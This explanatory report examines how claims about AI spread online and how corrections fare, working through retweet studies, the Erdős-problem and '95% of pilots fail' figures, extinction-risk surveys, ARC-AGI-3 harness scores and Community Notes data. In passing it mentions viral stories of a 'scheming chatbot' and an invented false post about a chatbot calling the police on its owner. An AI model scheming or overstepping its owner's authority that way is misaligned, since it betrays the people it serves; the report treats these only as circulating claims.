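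| Factor | Estimated exponent | 95% interval | Effect of doubling the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (c) | 4.61 | 3.48 to 5.68 | About 24 times as likely |
| Followers (d) | 0.36 | 0.01 to 1.66 | About 1.3 times as likely |
| Earlier retweets (a) | 0.30 | 0.00 to 0.92 | About 1.2 times as likely |

The estimate for age was too uncertain to use. Taken at face value, the results mean that content mattered enormously and the author's following mattered a little. They also mean that users didn't favor tweets just because they were already popular, which counts against a strong conformist bias.

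The simulation gave each tweet a random attractiveness score, M, that was not measured from the real tweets. The large content effect therefore means only that some tweets did far better than followers, popularity and age could explain. To find out what made tweets attractive, Youngblood and colleagues separately analyzed the wording of the real ones. Tweets that were one standard deviation more negative got only about 4% more retweets according to the paper's table, or 5.7% according to its text. This effect is small compared with the content effect in the simulation.

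The same analysis found a much larger effect for follower count. Users with one standard deviation more followers got about 50% more retweets. Differences between users also accounted for 61% of the variation in retweets, which could reflect prestige, a bigger audience or a talent for writing popular tweets. Youngblood and colleagues trust the simulation more on this point because it takes into account when users were active and how long each tweet had been available.

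But the result also depended on how the simulation was built. An earlier draft, *Cultural transmission bias in the spread of voter fraud conspiracy theories*, used the same tweets and estimated the follower exponent at 2.21, with a narrow interval of 1.69 to 2.50. It reported a strong demonstrator bias, a tendency to copy people because of who they are, which includes prestige bias. The published version gave each simulated user a real user's combination of followers and activity, among other changes, and the estimate fell to 0.36. The content effect appeared in both versions.

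Twitter's algorithm further limits the conclusions because it chose which tweets to show people partly by who wrote them and how much engagement they had received. If popular accounts got more retweets, it may have been because readers respected them or because Twitter showed their tweets to more people. Even without an algorithm, an account with more followers appears in more feeds, and the researchers didn't have data on who followed whom. They therefore treat the results on followers and earlier retweets as provisional.

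The researchers are more confident about negativity, because the algorithm didn't use a tweet's emotional tone. That only partly solves the problem. If negative tweets get slightly more engagement at first and the algorithm promotes tweets with high engagement, it will amplify negative tweets without measuring their tone. The study also covered only people who already promoted the fraud claims. Many of them may have searched for tweets by hashtag, so an author's following would matter less than usual. The results may not apply to someone who happens to see a post about AI in their feed.

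### Sharing for reputation and allies

Acerbi argues that researchers should focus more on what people want when they share something. In his view, people on social media are mainly looking after their reputations and alliances, and spreading information is often a by-product. If so, someone who shares a story about a scheming chatbot may be showing friends that they take the danger seriously, and someone who shares a chatbot's silly mistake may be showing that the hype hasn't fooled them, though both may also believe what they post.

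It is easy to mistake the effect of promotion for a preference of the audience. Acerbi gives the example of women's research papers, which get less attention on social media than men's. A 2025 study found that women are much less likely to promote their own papers, even compared with men of similar status and productivity, so the gap may not mean that readers prefer work by men. Similarly, part of the gap between Coxon and Sharma could come from how much each of them, and their supporters, promoted the post.

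Many predictions of Acerbi's proposal are still untested. One is that people who earn money from their posts will respond more quickly to view counts than people who don't.

### Paid and organized promotion

Some people share claims about AI because an organization pays or trains them to. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley for experienced online creators. During the program, fellows had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, including lost jobs as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

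AI companies and their allies also pay to influence opinion. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back super PACs, US political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. These groups call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who now has his own super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The newspaper doesn't report how much the super PACs spend, so readers can't tell from its figures which side spends more.

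Hosts don't always agree with their sponsors. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science show SciShow, which got 1.8 million views, but its host, Hank Green, told a newspaper that he leaned toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The sponsorship still exposed viewers to the topic, and that alone can make a danger easier to recall.

Coxon's post also had help. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the post appeared, and three accounts that focus on AI policy quoted the post within 15 minutes, according to paddo, who considers this an ordinary press arrangement. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to amplify the post, but he calls the episode opportunistic coordination, not a mass political campaign, and thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking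 Playbook*, sees a well-organized attempt at media manipulation, but accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. Goertzel founded SingularityNET, a project to build advanced AI, so he has an interest in the debate too.

People often accuse the labs of using talk of catastrophe as advertising, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, which would be unlikely to raise OpenAI's share price.

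A warning is stronger evidence that the speaker means it when they have something to lose by giving it. Suppose that 20% of researchers who fear AI would resign with a public warning. If 10% of researchers who don't fear it would do the same because they would benefit, a warning only doubles the odds that the speaker is sincere. If they would lose by it and only 1% would do it, a warning multiplies those odds by 20. Similarly, an executive's statement that AI is safe is weak evidence of what they believe, since most people in that job would say so regardless. An executive who delays a profitable product over a safety problem gives much stronger evidence of being worried about it.

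## Checking the numbers in headlines about AI

A number makes a claim sound as though somebody counted something, and usually somebody did. Most mistakes come from what people leave out when they repeat the number. For example, the headline "95% of AI pilots fail" leaves out the number of companies, the kind of pilot and the meaning of "fail". These details are easy to drop because each takes another sentence to explain and the headline doesn't look wrong without them.

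People can also easily copy a number exactly while changing the words around it, so two people can use the same figure to describe different things. The retelling experiments described earlier are consistent with this, but none compared how long people kept repeating a number with how long they kept repeating its denominator, so the explanation is partly a guess.

The same thing happens with benchmarks, the standard tests that people use to compare AI models. A benchmark headline reduces a test result to one number or one achievement. Take an imaginary one, "AI beats doctors 90% of the time". A reader can check it with five questions, in this order:

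1. Who or what did the researchers count? It could be 90% of doctors, 90% of patients or 90% of exam questions.
2. Out of how many? Nine cases out of ten and 900 out of 1,000 both make 90%.
3. Under which setup, and what counted as success? The AI may have read tidy written summaries instead of talking to patients.
4. Compared with what? The doctors may have been students, or may have had two minutes per case.
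5. Was the result new? An older program may have scored 92%.

The order matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. For example, working out the margin of error on "95% of pilots" is pointless if the 95% does not refer to pilots.

### GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in 2023, on a website that labels each one open or solved. In October 2025, people at OpenAI posted on X about what GPT-5 had done with some of the open ones. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes three of the posts:

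| Who posted | What GPT-5 had done, in their words | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Sébastien Bubeck | "Solved" one problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago" | It found an old paper |
| Mark Sellke | Identified ten problems "listed as open" | Unclear |
| Kevin Weil | "Found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" | It produced ten new proofs |

Bubeck's post began by calling GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search", which was a fair description of the work. Sellke's post described ten problems as "listed as open". Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, kept the number in his later post but called the problems "previously unsolved" and added that they had all been open for decades. The phrase "found solutions" made the change easy to miss, because it can mean either locating existing solutions or working out new ones. The tech site The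 Decoder points out that Bubeck also used the phrase, despite knowing what GPT-5 had contributed.

Bloom replied that "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper solving the problem. Of the 111 problems whose status changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some changed only because somebody had rediscovered or verified an older proof. Bloom's correction also changed in the retelling, since eWeek quotes Bloom as calling Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", while The Decoder uses the milder "misinterpretation".

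Weil's claim fails the first and last checks, because the ten things counted were papers, and the solutions in them were not new. An accurate version would be "GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that a website listed as open". Finding them was still useful, since Bloom had missed the papers.

Two months later, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, made nearly the same mistake. He and a friend, Liam Price, had been giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and wrote that it seemed to be the first time an AI had by itself solved an Erdős problem that no human had already solved. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper.

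By January 4, 2026, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. More results followed:

| Date | Result | Problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | A team led by Google DeepMind solved 4 and found old solutions to 9 | 700 |
| Spring 2026 | Price solved problem 1196 using GPT-5.4 Pro | Not reported |
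| May 2026 | A second DeepMind team's agent solved 9 | 353 |
| May 2026 | An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture | Not reported |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra solved 3 more | Not reported |

The first DeepMind team counted new solutions separately from rediscovered ones, a distinction missing from Weil's post. Of the 13 problems it dealt with, nine already had solutions in print, so counting all 13 as AI discoveries would have more than tripled the true figure. The second team's success rate was 2.5%, compared with 0.6% for the first, but the second team used only problems that someone had already written in formal logic, so the difference doesn't show that the AI had become four times as good.

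Some of these results were important. Mathematicians had worked on problem 1196 for 60 years without success, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The unit distance conjecture, from 1946, proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements that exceed that limit. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that a human's paper with the same result would have deserved acceptance by a top mathematics journal "without any hesitation". Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a far more famous problem, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude.

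Weil's post was false when it appeared, but much of what it seemed to say about AI's abilities came true within a year. The articles that corrected it cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that AI was most useful for tedious work such as searching the literature. That view was reasonable in October 2025, but by the following summer it was out of date as a description of AI's limits.

### The company AI projects that supposedly failed

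The next claim suits people who think AI is overrated. In August 2025, NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, released a report on how companies were using generative AI, and news outlets reported that 95% of companies' AI pilots (small trials run before adopting a tool widely) were failing. Investors noticed, and shares in several technology companies fell that week.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers and gives AI risk a high priority, went back to the report's own figures. For every 100 organizations, they work out like this:

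| Stage | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Looked into custom AI tools | 60 |
| Ran a pilot | 20 |
| Successfully put a tool to use | 5 |

The 95 that supposedly failed include 80 that never ran a pilot. Among the 20 that did, the rates are:

success rate = 5 / 20 = 25%

failure rate = 15 / 20 = 75%

A claim about all organizations had become a claim about pilots. The mistake came from the report rather than from journalists, since the report itself described its results as a 95% failure rate. A reporter had to look at the chart to catch it, and Wiblin says the report was available only to people who filled in a request form.

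Readers could also have found a problem using only the news story. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) reports that tools succeeded 67% of the time when companies bought them and a third as often, or about 22%, when companies built their own. If every tool was either bought or built, the overall success rate must lie between 22% and 67%, so it can't be the 5% implied by the headline. The two sets of figures must use different denominators or different definitions of success.

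The sample was also small. Kahn reports 150 interviews with executives and a survey of 350 employees, but Wiblin found that the report describes 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the interviews alone, which would mean two or three companies. If 3 out of 52 succeeded, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that would fit the data) runs from about 1% to 16%.

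The corrected figure of 25% is even less reliable. If 20% of 52 organizations ran pilots, that is about ten, and three successes out of ten are consistent with any true rate from about 7% to 65%. The division is correct, but with so few pilots, 25% shouldn't be used as a headline either.

The definition of success was strict. A tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, and the report doesn't define either word. A project that broke even counted as a failure, and so did one on course to make money the following year. Wiblin concludes that a 25% success rate is very impressive. That might be true, but about ten companies are too few to support that conclusion either.

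The figure also covers only custom tools that companies made or bought for a particular task. At more than 90% of the companies, staff regularly used generative AI for their work, often several times a day. Many readers would probably count that as successful, but the report excludes this use because it mainly helped individuals and did little for profits. The projects also used 2024 models, so the results are weak evidence of what companies can do with current ones.

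Kahn considers MIT's 95% not very different from the results of two other surveys. Capgemini, a consulting firm, found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots. But the three surveys measured different things. A company can put a tool into production without profiting from it, or keep a pilot going without putting it into production. The most useful comparison would be with other new software judged by the same six-month standard, but none of these surveys provides one.

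Both writers mention the authors' interests. NANDA develops systems in which AI agents work together, and the report recommends such systems as the solution to the failures it describes. Kahn saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results, but Wiblin thinks the authors repeatedly interpreted weak data in their own favor, though sincerely. Wiblin's employer encourages people to take advanced AI seriously, so it has a reason to welcome a success rate five times as high. These interests are a good reason to check the division, but they don't change the correct answer.

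### The researchers who see a 10% chance of extinction

People who worry about AI often cite a statistic from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group surveyed people connected with two large machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign against harmful technology, said in a talk called *The AI Dilemma* that half of more than 700 top researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of human extinction from future AI.

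Nirit Weiss-Blatt checked the survey's data in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. AI Impacts had put the questions about extinction to only some of the survey's 738 respondents. One asked how likely it was that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Of the 162 people who answered it, 81 put the chance at 10% or higher.

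The same 81 people produce very different percentages:

| 81 people out of | Share |
|---|---|
| 162 who answered the question | 50% |
| 738 who took part in the survey | 11% |
| About 4,300 whom AI Impacts contacted | 2% |

The first figure is the right one. The other two count people who didn't answer as though they had answered below 10%. Harris and Raskin had the right percentage but applied it to the wrong group, which made the result sound as if it came from more than four times as many people. A critic who said that only 11% of those surveyed saw a 10% risk would be making a worse mistake.

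Weiss-Blatt calls the claim false and says it is a stretch to turn 81 people into half of all AI researchers. But surveys always use a few people to describe many, and 162 answers are enough to be informative. Chance alone would usually move a result of 50% by no more than 8 percentage points in either direction.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. Only 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. Suppose half of them would answer 10% or more. If none of the people who ignored the survey would give that answer, the share among everyone contacted would be 8.5% (0.5 × 17%). If all of them would, it would be 91.5% (8.5% + 83%). Neither extreme is plausible, but the result could depend heavily on who chose to reply. Researchers who fear AI or are excited about it may be more likely to answer a survey about its future.

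People who repeated the result also simplified the question. Harris wrote on Twitter that half of the researchers "thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES", but the question included futures in which people survive without power. The question also set no time limit, so someone thinking of the next 20 years and someone thinking of the next 1,000 could have given the same answer for different reasons.

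The later survey was much larger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace, who had also led the 2022 survey, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. "Half" is near the top of that range, so "between about two-fifths and half, depending on the question" would be more accurate.

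This addresses the objection that the statistic rests on 81 people, but not the low response rate, because most of the people invited to the later survey didn't answer either. The same person also led both surveys, and Weiss-Blatt complains that AI Impacts has received most of its money from organizations concerned about AI risk. A repeat by people without those connections would be more convincing than another large sample. Like the endorsements of Coxon's post, both surveys are better evidence of what researchers believe than of what AI will do.

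### GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize scores AI models partly on how many actions they need, because a player who understands a game wastes fewer moves.

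In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* announced in its title that OpenAI's new model had scored 100%, though users were pointing out flaws. The score is real and appears in ARC Prize's own table, *Results*, which lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, dated November 17. But the table gives one score per model, without the setup used. Faisal, writing about results that ARC Prize released on December 4, reports that Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one.

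The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can remember and do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which analyzes the version released in September, describes the two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer built. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can still use earlier work.

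The choice of harness also changes which model comes first:

| Model | Adapted setup | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Claude's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's unlabeled table. It presumably belongs in the adapted column, because Claude's standard score is much lower. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude by about 2 points on one setup and loses by about 11 on the other, and the headlines "OpenAI leads on ARC-AGI-3" and "Anthropic leads on ARC-AGI-3" would both be true.

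Scores can also depend on the model's reasoning effort setting. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the published figure is the best of the six. On the adapted harness, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%.

Mixing the two setups makes progress look faster than it was. ARC Prize's table gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, an apparent gain of 92 points in two months. But the July score came from the standard harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. On that harness, the gain was still very large, at about 55 points (from 7.8% to 62.7%).

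OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before GPT-6 came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept and its old context condensed, two features that the Provider Adapter later used. OpenAI argued that a test always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize answered that it avoided company-specific settings to compare models fairly.

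Both arguments are reasonable, because the two scores are useful for different purposes. The adapted score is more informative for someone choosing a product, who will normally use it with its memory features on, while comparing models under identical conditions requires the standard score. ARC Prize now says it will report both. The adapted setup scored higher without using more computing, since GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 with it and $26,000 without it.

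The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects OpenAI's figure, but its title goes too far. The same two features only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so they can't explain a score of 99.9% without a better model. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% was also the best score on the standard harness when ARC Prize published it.

It is less clear how new the 100% was. Faisal calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model to reach it, but GPT-6 Astra had come within a tenth of a point two months earlier. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a system called Tycho, which scored 100.0% in July. Tycho played the public demonstration games, which its makers could study beforehand, whereas ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra used games it keeps mostly private. Tycho is also a model inside a system its makers designed for working out such games, so its score doesn't contradict Faisal's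 claim. The rise from 62.7% to 70.3% on the standard harness is a better measure of how much OpenAI's model improved between September and November than the last tenth of a point on the other harness.

A perfect score doesn't mean the model has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said at the test's launch that beating it would not prove AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, agreed but still called the September result impressive.

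*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) also reproduces ARC Prize's post from that day, which gave both scores in one line, 63% and "99% via a new provider adapter harness". The opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only 99.9% and doesn't mention the harness. By November the number was 100%, and a reader who checked ARC Prize's table would have found that number confirmed, but not the 70.3%.

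## Measuring how far claims and corrections travel

Publishing a correction doesn't mean that the people who saw the mistake will hear about it. Six measurements help show whether they do:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | People who saw the claim, and people who saw the correction | View counts include the same person several times |
| Speed | Time the claim took to reach a set number of people, such as 10,000 | A fast start may only mean that the first account was large |
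| Depth | Longest chain of reshares from the first post | Popular posts tend to have longer chains anyway |
| Delay | Time between the claim and the correction | A correction can exist for hours before the public can see it |
| Overlap | People who saw both, divided by people who saw the claim | Some of them may have seen the correction first |
| Acknowledgment | Later mentions that include the correction, divided by all later mentions | Some people mention a claim without relying on it |

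If 500 people share a post directly from a celebrity's page, it has spread broadly but only one step deep. If a post passes from friend to friend 12 times, it is 12 steps deep, even if few people share it at each step. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2024) describes the first pattern as a burst of sharing at a single level and the second as persistent resharing.

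Overlap is often the most useful of the six measures and the hardest to obtain, because outsiders rarely have records of who saw which post. A survey can estimate it, though some people will have forgotten what they saw.

### A correction that misses its audience

All the numbers in this example are invented. A post falsely reports that a chatbot called the police about its owner, and a million people see it. Two days later, a television program corrects the story for two million viewers, 60,000 of whom had seen the post.

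overlap = 60,000 / 1,000,000 = 6%

The correction reached twice as many people as the claim, but it missed 94% of those who had seen the claim. Most of the correction's viewers, 1.94 million people, first heard the false story from the program that corrected it.

A correction can miss most of a claim's audience even if nobody avoids it. If the country has 50 million adults, the program that carried the correction reached 4% of them. By chance, it would have reached 40,000 of the 1 million people who saw the post, so the actual overlap of 60,000 is better than chance. To reach half of the claim's audience by chance alone, a correction would need 25 million viewers.

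The following month, 500 people post about the story and 40 of them mention that it was false, so the acknowledgment rate is 8%. A company that reported only the two million viewers would make the correction look successful.

### True and false news on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, made the best-known comparison of how true and false claims travel. They collected verdicts from six fact-checking organizations, which agreed with one another 95 to 98% of the time. They looked for Twitter replies from 2006 to 2017 that linked to those organizations' websites, found the tweet each reply was answering, and collected its retweets. An original tweet and its retweets form a cascade, so a story that ten people tweet independently has ten cascades. The data included about 126,000 cascades and 3 million people.

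True cascades rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True cascades took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They never went more than 10 retweets deep, while some false ones went beyond 19. The gap was largest for political news but appeared in every category, including science.

The people who spread false news had fewer followers on average, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently, so large audiences can't explain the result. After allowing for these differences, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a false tweet was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. Removing automated accounts from the data made little difference, because they sped up the spread of true and false news about equally.

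Novelty may be part of the explanation. The researchers compared rumors with the tweets that about 5,000 sampled users had seen in the previous 60 days, and false rumors resembled those tweets less than true ones did. Replies to false rumors also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. These findings are consistent with a content bias, but the researchers don't claim to have shown that novelty causes retweeting.

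The study compared individual cascades rather than whole stories. True stories were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades. When thousands of people tweet the same true newspaper report, each cascade may be small even if the story reaches more people in total than a false one that spreads from a single tweet. The study therefore doesn't show that false stories reached more people in total.

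### Comparing cascades of the same size

A cascade that reaches more people is usually also deeper and broader, so differences in depth and breadth between true and false cascades may only reflect a difference in size. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, tested this by comparing true and false cascades from the same data that had reached the same number of people. Nearly all the differences in structure disappeared. Differences between cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions remained after the same matching, so the method can detect real differences.

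The finding that false cascades were larger survives. Juul and Ugander attribute it to false news being more infectious, meaning that each person who sees it is more likely to pass it on. In a simple model where each share leads to r further shares on average, and r is below 1, the average size of a cascade is:

average number of shares = 1 / (1 − r)

If each share of a true story leads to an average of 0.8 further shares, cascades of true stories average 5 shares, including the first. If each share of a false story leads to 0.9, cascades of false stories average 10. Resharing that is one-eighth more frequent doubles the average cascade size, so a large gap in reach doesn't require a large difference in people's behavior.

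Readers also can't use the shape of a cascade to judge whether a claim is true. In Stanford's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander argues that warning people about stories that have passed through long chains would slow true and false news equally. He prefers asking people to consider a story's accuracy before they share it. Other researchers found that this reduced the sharing of false news but not of true news.

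### Why fact-checked stories are a biased sample

Fact-checkers seldom investigate a true story that nobody doubts, and this can make false claims look more viral than they are. Suppose 10% of 1,000 true claims and 10% of 1,000 false claims go viral. If fact-checkers examine half of the viral false claims and 5% of everything else, about 53% of the false claims they check will have gone viral, compared with 10% of the true ones.

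| | Viral and checked | Not viral and checked | Share of checked claims that went viral |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| True claims | 5 | 45 | 10% |

Among the checked claims, false ones seem about five times as likely to go viral as true ones, even though both actually go viral at the same rate. Other ways of choosing which claims to check could create the opposite bias, for example if people asked about true stories only once those stories were famous.

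Vosoughi and colleagues used a second sample to test whether the fact-checkers' choice of rumors had created the result. Three students, who didn't know about one another, judged 13,240 cascades that none of the fact-checking organizations had covered, and agreed on 90% of them. False rumors again spread further than true ones, which is good evidence that the fact-checkers' choices weren't the cause. However, a rumor-detection program had picked out these cascades, so they still didn't represent ordinary news.

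An earlier study of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook found that true rumors got more shares than false ones but spread to about the same depth. Vosoughi and colleagues consider that study less reliable because it was smaller and too early to capture the rise of false news after 2013. The two sites may also have differed.

The Twitter result is fairly strong evidence that false rumors spread faster and farther than true ones on that site before 2018. It is weaker evidence about claims shared on other sites now, and the study includes no separate analysis of claims about AI. Someone judging an AI claim would therefore need to guess how similar their own setting is to Twitter in that period.

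### What notes on X achieve

Attaching a correction to a post avoids part of the overlap problem, since anyone who sees the post afterward can also see the correction. X does this with Community Notes. Users write notes on posts they consider misleading, other users rate the notes, and a note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, compared posts that received a visible note with similar posts that did not. They measured how much reposting slowed in each group around the time the note appeared. Notes reduced later reposts by an average of 62%. The reduction grew from 39% in the first hour to 68% in the twelfth. Users also deleted 17.3% of their posts with visible notes, compared with 9.8% of those without.

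Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated a smaller reduction of 46.1% after a note appeared. Over the whole life of a post, the reduction was only 11.6%, because reposts from before the note had already happened. The two figures are related roughly like this:

total reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction in those reposts

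Dividing 11.6% by 46.1% gives about 25%, so around three-quarters of the reposts had probably occurred before the note appeared. Even a note that stopped all further reposting would therefore have prevented only about a quarter of the total. These estimates are rough because both percentages are averages over many posts.

The delays are long enough to explain this. In the data from Chuai and colleagues, the typical note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while posts with notes received half of the reposts from their first 36 hours within about 6 hours. Notes that appeared 4 to 8 hours after the post cut later reposts by 68%, compared with 46% for those that took 20 to 24 hours. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* also reports a long delay, with a median of more than 15 hours.

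*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that on misleading health posts, the first note took a median of 10.4 hours to appear in the system, and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. About 88% of notes never received a verdict. Some of those notes may have been wrong or unnecessary, so this doesn't mean that 88% of needed corrections failed.

AI's share of the Community Notes that X displayed reached 59% in early May 2026, according to *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, a chart based on X's public data. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI-written notes got a verdict after a median of 6.0 hours and human-written ones after 6.3, a difference that could be due to chance. People still have to agree on a note, however quickly AI writes it. AI could help more at the writing stage. R Street also found that AI-written notes needed only about a third as many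 ratings for each successful correction as human-written ones.

Attached notes reduce later sharing, but *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the system reduced engagement with misleading posts overall. Both results could arise because notes arrive late and appear on only a small share of posts. In the data from Chuai and colleagues, only 10.1% of notes ever became visible.

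Notes also don't seem to make the users they correct more careful. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared or, for comparison, would have appeared. A first correction changed the number of posts by about −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 2.6%), so even a 5% drop is unlikely. Misleading posts didn't detectably decrease either.

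After a correction, posting rose 10.2% among the quarter of accounts whose earlier posts an AI model had rated most misleading. These accounts may have been defending themselves or taking advantage of any attention the correction brought. The researchers tested 14 characteristics of accounts and their posts, which made a chance finding more likely, but this result held up after they adjusted for the number of tests.

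### When people accept a correction and still use the claim

Some people who see and believe a correction still reason as if the claim were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert demonstrated it in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994) with a series of messages about a fictional warehouse fire. Participants read early on that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty.

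The researchers then asked questions that required participants to infer what had happened, such as why the fire had produced so much smoke. Many participants blamed the paint or the gas, even though they remembered reading that the closet was empty. The correction had ruled out the cause of the fire without offering another. When the researchers gave evidence of a different cause, such as arson, participants mentioned the paint and gas much less.

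Overlap therefore overstates how well a correction has worked. A survey that measures only whether people have heard the correction will count as successes many of the participants who blamed the paint. It should also include a question whose answer depends on the claim, such as "Why did Facebook change its bargaining chatbots?" Someone who answers that the researchers were frightened is still relying on the false story.

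The experiment also suggests that a correction should explain what happened as well as deny the false claim. "Facebook did not shut down its chatbots out of fear" leaves readers wondering what did happen. The correction gives them another explanation if it adds that the researchers adjusted the bots to use ordinary English because they wanted bots that could bargain with people.

### Citations of findings that failed to replicate

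Scientists cite one another's papers, so later mentions of their claims are easier to trace than mentions of most people's claims. When researchers repeat an experiment and don't get the original result, that failure works as a correction, and one can check whether later papers mention the failure.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three projects that repeated experiments in psychology, economics and general science. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap didn't change significantly after the failures became public. Of the later citations they examined, only 12% mentioned the failure.

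The other 88% did not necessarily rely on a false result, since a paper may cite an experiment for its method or its question. But a reader who followed those citations would usually not have learned of the failure.

The study was itself badly retold. The paper describes papers that replicated as "cited 153 times less", and UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, repeats this. The number is a difference in citations, not a ratio. If a replicable paper has 200 citations, a paper with 153 more has 353, while one with 153 times as many would have 30,600. The summary of Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* made the same mistake with another figure, turning 300 more citations into "300 times more often".

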